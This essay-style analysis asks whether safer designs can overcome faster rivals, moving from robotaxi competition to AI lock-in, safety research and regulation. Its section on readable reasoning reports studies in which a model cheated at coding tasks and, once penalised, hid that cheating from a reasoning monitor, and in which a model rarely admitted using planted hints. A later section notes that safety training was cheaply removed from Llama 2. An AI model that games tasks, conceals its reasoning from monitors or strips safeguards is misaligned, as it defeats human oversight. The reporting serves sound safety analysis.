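Waymo looks more like a pioneer that kept its lead than a latecomer. Its public driverless service in Phoenix opened about 20 months before Cruise charged its first driverless fare, and more than five years before Tesla removed its safety monitors.

San Francisco is the best counterexample, because Cruise was charging for driverless rides there 14 months before Waymo was. Cruise was ahead in permits and ambition, but Chen and Shladover's figures show that Waymo had driven more driverless miles in the city by August 2023.

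The case fails two of the four tests for a safer design losing to a faster one, because the safer design mostly arrived first and its rivals didn't take its market. It is good evidence that a developer can expand carefully without losing its lead, but much weaker evidence on whether a careful developer could catch up.

### Could a cheaper car still win?

In October 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the Cybercab would cost less than $30,000. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also fits its cars with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Waymo does not publish what its cars cost.

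Suppose a Waymo costs $120,000 and a Tesla Cybercab $30,000, each lasts 300,000 miles, and half of those miles carry a passenger. (In California, 48 per cent of Waymo's miles were empty last quarter.) The vehicle then costs Waymo 80 cents per passenger mile and Tesla 20 cents. On an average California ride of 4.25 miles, Tesla could charge $2.55 less.

Suppose the cheaper car is only as safe as Waymo's human benchmark, with 3.77 injury crashes per million miles instead of Waymo's 0.67. A passenger's added chance of being in such a crash would be about one in 76,000 per ride. Most people would notice the $2.55 saving but not the added risk. Riders can compare prices on their phones before every trip, so the ease of switching that helped Waymo when Cruise closed would help Tesla.

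A cheaper rival would still need enough cars in each city to keep waiting times short, but Waymo's lead in Phoenix does little to help it in a city where both companies are new. Waymo is trying to grow before it faces such a rival. It reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its new Ojai van, which it opened to all riders in three cities in August, uses fewer sensors than its older cars.

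Liability could matter as much as the price of the car. Counting the miles driven without passengers, the cheaper car in this example would cause one extra injury crash for every 38,000 rides and save its passengers about $97,000 on those rides. If the company had to pay the full cost of each crash, and the average cost was more than $97,000, its fares would have to rise by more than the cheaper car had saved.

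## How locked in are today's AI designs?

A robotaxi passenger can switch companies between trips, but a business that uses AI has more to change because it builds tools and automated work around the model it chooses. Nearly every model on offer also uses the same technical approach, a large neural network trained on specialised chips. Lock-in could occur at any of these levels. It seems weak for the choice of model, stronger for the tools, and hardest to judge for the technical approach.

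### Do customers change models?

In January 2026 about 4 per cent of OpenAI's business customers cancelled each month, according to Ramp, and Anthropic lost customers at nearly the same rate. If every customer were equally likely to leave, 39 per cent would cancel within a year. But about 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, so most had added a supplier rather than switched.

Larger firms behave similarly. Costa (2026), in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, cites a survey by the venture firm Menlo Ventures in which only 11 per cent of teams had changed provider in a year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. In another survey, by Andreessen Horowitz, 81 per cent of very large companies were using or testing at least three families of models. (Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, as Costa warns.)

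The 11 per cent figure may overstate lock-in, because a firm with several suppliers can move work between them without dropping any. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, originally used only OpenAI's models. It then found that seven models, three of them from other developers, beat its original system on a legal benchmark Harvey had created. It now sends different tasks to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

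New buyers are even better evidence, because they would follow the market leader if network effects were strong. In early 2026 OpenAI still had more business customers than Anthropic, yet Anthropic won about 70 per cent of the first-time buyers who chose one of the two, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026).

Staying put does have some advantages. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists chat histories that do not transfer, connections to other programs, and prompts and tests tuned to one model. These matter less on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send each request to whichever model they like. Taboga estimates its weekly traffic as follows, counting as "closed" the models whose weights the developer keeps private:

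| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

About five sixths of the traffic added in the first half of 2026 went to models other than the four leaders. The leaders' traffic still nearly tripled, so their rivals grew mainly by winning new work, much as the safety bicycle won new riders. Users also try late arrivals soon after release. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that use of a new model on OpenRouter rose quickly and levelled off within weeks.

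The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. A safer model could also enter the market through such switching, but it would need to offer something that customers notice. Because switching is easy, they could leave it just as quickly for a cheaper model. Google and Microsoft are partly protected because, as Ramp points out, they bundle AI with office software that businesses already use.

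### Is an agent platform harder to leave?

Many companies now run AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps. An *agent platform* is the software that decides which tools each agent may use and what happens when a step fails. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports on a survey of businesses that VentureBeat, a technology news site, ran in August 2026. Of the 75 businesses that used OpenAI's platform, 52 (69 per cent) called it their primary one, compared with 17 (38 per cent) of the 45 that used Anthropic's.

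Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap. If these were random samples, the true difference would probably lie between 14 and 49 percentage points. But the 169 qualified respondents, all at organisations with at least 100 employees, chose to take part, and firms that used both platforms counted in both groups.

The survey answers show where firms do most of their building, but not how much it would cost them to rebuild elsewhere, and even a perfect sample would not have changed that. A firm has only one primary platform, so a supplier that customers usually add second will score low however hard it is to leave. Ramp's data suggest that Anthropic was often the second supplier. To measure switching costs, researchers would have to ask firms how long their last move took, or follow the same firms after a price rise.

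The leading platform also changed from Microsoft's in the spring to Anthropic's in June, back to Microsoft's in July and then to OpenAI's in August. The sample was different each time, so these changes don't show rapid switching. When asked for their main concern about letting a model provider control their agents, 27 of the 169 respondents chose lock-in, and another 48 chose a similar worry, inflexibility across models and tools.

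The platform could matter more than the model. Suppose a safer model would save a firm $50,000 a year in errors. If the firm only has to retest its prompts, at a cost of $5,000, switching pays for itself in just over five weeks. If the model works only on a different platform, and the firm must rebuild 40 automated tasks at $3,000 each, switching takes almost two and a half years to pay for itself. A safer latecomer would therefore benefit from working on the platforms customers already have, and shared protocols can make that easier.

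### The hardware lottery

Customers can choose only among the kinds of AI that somebody has developed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea may win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better.

Designing a new chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million, and the investment pays off only if people use the chip for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for calculations that already have many paying users. Research that relies on those calculations runs fast and cheaply, so more researchers take it up and improve it, which gives chip makers even more reason to design for the same calculations. Other ideas run slowly, get less research and do badly in comparisons.

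Suppose an alternative to today's neural networks needs half as many calculations but can use only a tenth of a standard chip's speed. Training it takes five times as long, so a researcher with a fixed budget will probably reject it. On an equally fast chip designed for the alternative, training would take half as long as it does for today's networks.

Neural networks once lost out to faster rivals. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. In the 2000s researchers began to use graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and animation. Hooker describes a 2012 Google project that needed 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

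Chips now suit neural networks, and some kinds more than others. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to recognise rotated objects better. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, could hold back text diffusion models, which start from noise and refine a whole passage at once.

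The hardware lottery seems to apply to today's AI, but that doesn't mean the winning design is worse. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. In 2020 Hooker doubted that building ever larger networks was sustainable, but those networks have since improved enormously. Their success shows that they were a good bet, though no alternative has had comparable investment. Researchers can also influence which chips get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends developing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it.

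There is no reason to assume that the ideas that lost were safer. Capsule networks, for example, were meant to improve image recognition. Most current proposals for safer AI could run on the same chips as other AI, so funding may be a bigger obstacle for them than hardware. Mabrok (2026) points out in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that grant agencies favour projects with preliminary results, which are easier to produce with established methods.

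### Is AI repeating the history of reactors?

Developers usually train a model to predict text, which gives it most of its abilities, and only afterwards train it to behave well. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) compare this with early nuclear power. Engineers first focused on getting energy from a reactor, then added safety devices to designs with inherent weaknesses. Those devices could fail in exceptional circumstances, as they did at Chernobyl.

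Aydin and colleagues propose rewriting the training text so that a model learns good values from the start. A passage on forestry, for example, might become a lesson from a kind grandfather who also teaches care for the land. The added safety would require rewriting a vast amount of text and would make the model harder for businesses to adapt to other purposes. They report no experiment of their own, but they cite encouraging earlier work on using human feedback during initial training.

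The comparison with reactors is useful but can mislead. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) agree that removing a hazard is better than controlling it, and that AI research neglects designs that do this. But they argue that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and their incentives, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. On this view, a model trained to behave well could still do harm in a badly run company.

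The case for reactor cores with a low power density also rests on well-understood physics, while nobody has a comparably secure theory of how early training would set a model's values. The outlook for AI is better in one respect. A safer training method that worked could spread much faster than a new reactor, because power companies run a reactor for decades while AI developers replace their models every few months. Developers might also copy only part of the method, as the builders of light water reactors did with passive cooling.

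### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a larger change in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to calculate how probable an answer is. They argue that a system without goals has no motive to deceive people or to avoid being switched off. They acknowledge that a Scientist AI might still become an agent, either by accident or because somebody modified it.

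Customers who want an AI that does their work would be giving up a lot for safety with a Scientist AI, since it would only answer questions. It could instead act as a guardrail, estimating the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. Customers could then add it to the agents they already use rather than replace them.

A guardrail also has to be affordable. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful model. A Scientist AI as capable as the model it guarded would probably roughly double the cost of computing, and it is unclear why anyone would then keep using the untrusted model. This is a strong objection to claims that a guardrail can guarantee safety, but a weaker one to using a guardrail to stop most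 harm.

Bengio launched LawZero, an organisation to build the system, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. That is about what Hooker says it costs to design a single chip. By July 2026 LawZero had a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would monitor and block other models (Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026)). In November Be Giant still described the system as under construction, so the case for its safety is theoretical so far.

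### AI that carries a proof

Other researchers want AI systems to come with mathematical proofs of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts: a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification. Such a proof can support a stronger safety claim than any test could, because it can cover every situation the world model includes.

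The cost of proving that software meets its specification used to be mainly labour. Researchers spent about 20 person-years on such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which had only about 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take around 2,300 person-years. AI models can now write long proofs that a computer can check, which should make this work much cheaper.

The specification is a harder problem. Engineers might prove that a robot arm never moves outside its cage, but the proof won't protect a worker who climbs in if nobody thought to include that case. This is the kind of accident Kroll and colleagues describe, in which every component works as intended. The best results so far are for well-defined software like seL4, and specifying "harm" for a general-purpose chatbot is much harder.

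### Reasoning that people can read

Many leading models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and a person or another model can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Unlike Scientist AI, this design is already in wide use, so the main danger is that developers will abandon it for models that reason in strings of numbers. Those models might be more efficient, but people could not read their reasoning.

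In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tested monitors on a model that sometimes cheated at coding tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught about 95 per cent of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught about 60 per cent. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. In another study that year, Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only about a quarter of the time. Readable reasoning is therefore useful but incomplete evidence of what a model is doing.

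OpenAI reported in December 2025 that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one and have reasoning that was easier to monitor, but would need more computing power. Taboga notes that developers hide or summarise their models' reasoning because rivals could use it to train copies. The developer can still read the full version, but customers and outside researchers often can't.

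### Would AI-assisted research help a latecomer?

AI may help safer designs catch up. It can write proofs, adapt software to unusual chips and rebuild a customer's automated tasks on a new platform. In the heater town, if AI made engineers three times as fast, they would finish the Ward's four months of extra tests in about 40 days. Only about 133 Dashes would be in use by then, so the Ward would win because its £40 advantage per buyer would exceed the Dash's £27.

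But the Dash's engineers could use the same AI. In those 40 days they could make four months' worth of improvements, so their lead in knowledge would be as large as before. Only their lead in customers would shrink, because households would still buy only 100 heaters a month. The leader in an AI race may gain even more, since it can use its best models before anyone else. If AI made the leader four times as fast and a safer rival three times as fast, the rival could finish a 24-month project in eight months, but the leader would make 32 months of progress in that time.

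Using AI for research could also favour the approach already ahead. Mabrok suggests using AI to explore neglected ideas, but warns that it could become a "lock-in amplifier". A model trained on published research has been trained on far more material about transformers than about their alternatives, so it will probably be better at improving transformers.

Faster engineers can't shorten some of a safer design's delay. For example, they would not make the Ward's 750 heater-years of fire-free use accumulate any sooner.

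## Can a safety-first AI developer set the defaults?

A developer that cannot shorten its own testing may still persuade its rivals to test more. Anthropic's founders started the company partly in the hope of such a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects it to work in several ways. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its safety practices to hire people who care about safety. Published risk analyses also help outsiders judge the whole industry.

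Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

He denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he admits to a tension. A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

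### Does joining the race speed it up?

Critics think a safety-first developer's acceleration of the AI race matters more than the example it sets. On 8 October 2026, Bengio (2026) told researchers at the leading companies, in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, that their safety work was "not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race". He wrote that this work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He accepts that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks, but he rejects each company's belief that it must arrive first because only it would use the technology morally. Two weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he had complained that the companies admit the danger and then say they are locked in a race.

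Bengio has an interest here too, since he would like some of these people to join LawZero. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, at least five times its starting funding.

Some people who have left agree with part of his argument. Benton (2026) says in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Benton was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, so someone who leaves a developer can still have influence over developers.

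The best argument for staying is the one Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, made in *The Checklist*, that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. That argument is weaker now that outsiders can download a model about three months behind the best public ones, by Sebastian Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). But they still can't study the stronger models companies keep private.

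Whether a careful company should join the race depends on how much its example reduces the danger. In Gan's model, a third racing lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent. To offset this, the third lab would have to reduce the danger at any given speed by nearly half. It would need to do even better because labs in the model speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain. However, the comparison assumes that nobody else would have taken the third lab's place.

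### What did rivals copy?

The clearest example of imitation is the *frontier safety framework*, a document in which a developer says what dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including xAI, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks of their own. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would choose for itself. By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

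METR has made the document easy to copy. Its *pre frontier safety framework* is a template for developers of less advanced models, with optional passages in brackets. A model counts as less advanced if it scores below every benchmark threshold in a list, and METR set those thresholds conservatively below the best scores at the time.

Governments then took up the idea. The European Union's code of practice of July 2025 asks developers to write a framework and decide in advance which risks they will accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York has a similar requirement, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. One company's voluntary policy became a legal duty for its American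 rivals in under three years, which is a success for the race to the top.

The binding limits did not spread the same way. Neither the European code nor SB 53 limits how dangerous a model may be, so developers still set that limit themselves. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic was earning about every eight minutes by the summer of 2026. Anthropic has since loosened its promise to pause.

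Suppose the council in the heater town had required each maker to publish a limit on fires and keep to it. The Ward's maker sets its limit at one fire a year per 1,000 heaters, and the Dash's maker sets its limit at five. Both obey the rule, and the Dash still goes on sale four months earlier. But the Ward's maker can no longer drop its valve without publicly changing its limit. Published frameworks therefore make it easier to see when a developer abandons a safer design, but do little to stop faster rivals from displacing it.

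### Giving a design away

In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free specification for connecting AI models to other software, such as calendars and databases. Connecting ten AI applications to 50 tools would otherwise take 500 separate connectors, one for each pairing. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, or 60 in all. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced its support a few weeks later. In about a year Anthropic's design had become the industry's default, and in December 2025 the company handed it to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

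MCP is not a safety design, because it connects models to more tools, which lets somebody who tricks a model do more damage. The first version did not specify how a remote tool should check who was connecting to it. A revision in March 2025 added a method but made it optional, which resembles the old software habit of releasing products first and fixing them later.

Rivals adopted MCP because it was useful immediately. An application that added MCP could use every existing MCP tool and keep its old connectors. By contrast, the first railway to buy Janney couplers had almost no compatible cars to connect to.

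A few safety methods have spread as widely, and for much the same reason. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published the method in 2017 as a way to teach an AI goals that are hard to write down. Most chatbot developers now use some form of it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) found that people preferred a model trained this way to one more than 100 times larger trained without it, so other developers had a commercial reason to copy the method. It also helped make ChatGPT possible, so critics can fairly say that safety researchers' work sped up the race.

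Anthropic's "constitutional AI", published in 2022, has a model criticise and correct its own answers according to written principles. Two years later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that this approach had improved its V3 model's answers. DeepSeek still got one of the lowest safety grades from the Future of Life Institute, so copying a safety method doesn't make a company cautious.

Testing tools are free as well. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for evaluating models, in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which uses AI models to look for misbehaviour in other models. These tools make testing cheaper, but a developer can still release a model that does badly on the tests.

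### Can a safeguard survive in a model that anyone can retrain?

A developer can also build a safeguard into a model and then give the model away. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). On 3 December, a month after the weights became public, Raschka found that the model was still ahead of all other open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

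However, the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Moonshot's previous model, which had scored 33 per cent. Kimi K3.1 Pro is safer than it would have been without the filtering, but it is still much better at hacking than the model it replaced.

Anyone with the weights can also try to undo the safeguard. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk from April 2025, Bengio said that open-weight models help safety researchers, including his own group, and spread power more widely. But he warned that users can delete the code that enforces safety conditions or retrain the model to remove its safety training. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot for less than $200.

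Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data seems to protect it for longer than teaching it to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for several small models. The models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. They could still use dangerous information given in the prompt.

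Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. It relies on general programming skills, which customers want and Kimi K3.1 Pro has, and plenty of the material that was filtered out is on the internet. A capable attacker may be able to restore the lost 9.5 points without much trouble. But most companies that download a model have no reason to teach it to hack, so they will run the filtered version.

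There are many such companies. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They were making a case against China, and three examples don't show how common the practice is. Still, their report is consistent with the rapid growth on OpenRouter of developers outside the four American leaders.

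The firms chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough, not because they were safe. A free model can therefore make its developer's safety choices, careful or careless, the default for thousands of products.

A cautious developer would find this route hard to take. To displace Kimi, it would have to give away a model at least as good, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leading closed ones. After the release, the developer could no longer watch for misuse or withdraw the model if it found a flaw. Others could also retrain the model to hurt people, a risk Volvo didn't face when it shared its seat belt design.

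### What the companies have agreed to

A common rule does not depend on rivals wanting to copy a safer developer's design. The American industry's closest equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's owner SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

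The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and, as Gan notes, sets no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Its audits could still matter if they find problems that a board must answer for. But a signatory that tests for a week and passes its audit keeps its lead over one that tests for three months.

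Advocacy groups had asked for more. In a letter to Senate leaders that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued that the government must set binding standards because companies decide how far voluntary commitments go (ARI, 2026).

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei now wants binding rules as well. On 30 November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block training or releases. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders called on the same day for shared limits on how capable AI may become, and that Anthropic had recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

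A compulsory wait works differently from an audit. It takes away the advantage of skipping precautions, up to the length of the wait. If the heater town had required at least three months of tests, the Dash would have gone on sale on 1 April instead of 1 January. Its lead when the Ward arrived would have been 100 sales instead of 400, and the Ward would have won. The Ward's maker would have lost no time, because it was testing for four months anyway.

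If every developer waits equally long, their order stays the same, which benefits the company in the lead. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs and that the plan doesn't suit the many small custom models that businesses use.

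The arithmetic supports the first point. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in summer 2026, and 40 per cent of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, and some measures apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. But according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them. Exempting small custom models would also exempt many of the products that American firms are now building on Kimi and its competitors.

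Anthropic had already given its critics some evidence. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. SB 53 uses similar numbers to define the risks that developers must plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft would have used them to limit the government's power to block models.

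*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

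Amodei's November outline is much stricter than that draft and would slow Anthropic's own best models. That counts against the idea that he only wants to burden smaller rivals. The October draft shows why lawmakers should read a bill's text before trusting the reputation of the company that wrote it.

### Which rules would remove the advantage?

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious AI proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from June, when Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a plan to suspend state rules.

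| Proposal | Main requirement | Effect on a developer that skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits, by voluntary agreement | Keeps its lead |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Keeps its lead unless the government blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Cannot sell the model until approval, but can keep developing |
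| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators, safety standards, liability and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Loses most of its lead if the regulator uses its powers |
| Amodei's outline | Audits, evaluators and a 60- to 90-day wait | Loses up to the length of the wait |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to removing the advantage of being less careful. It would require models to be tested before a company uses them internally. This matters because a developer can gain a lead by using an untested model to help develop its successor. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would work like charging heater buyers for damage to the shops, but less well for a disaster that cost more than the developer could pay.

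None of this is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills got through House committees in the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January and may pass something, though the White House may be unreceptive (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Its emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is as long as the takeoff period in Gan's racing scenario.

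Somebody also has to decide what counts as safe enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal for specifying how it would override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that everything else would depend on. Most of these do not exist yet.

Standards bodies are slow to fill such gaps. The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023, but it describes how a company should manage risks and sets no limit on how large they may be. In 2023 the European Commission requested detailed standards by April 2025 to support the EU's AI Act. They were still unfinished that November, when the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to as late as December 2027. MCP could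 become a standard in a year because engineers can see at once whether two programs connect, but they have no comparably quick way to see whether a model is safe.

A national rule would also leave foreign rivals free to carry on. The best open-weight Chinese model, from Moonshot, is about three months behind, so a single 90-day wait could use up almost all of the American lead if Moonshot kept its pace. Moonshot might slow down, though, since followers learn partly from what the leaders release. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favors an international agreement but says it may be good to start with domestic regulation anyway. Amodei would combine a domestic rule with talks with China and continued controls on chip exports, which are meant to preserve the American lead.
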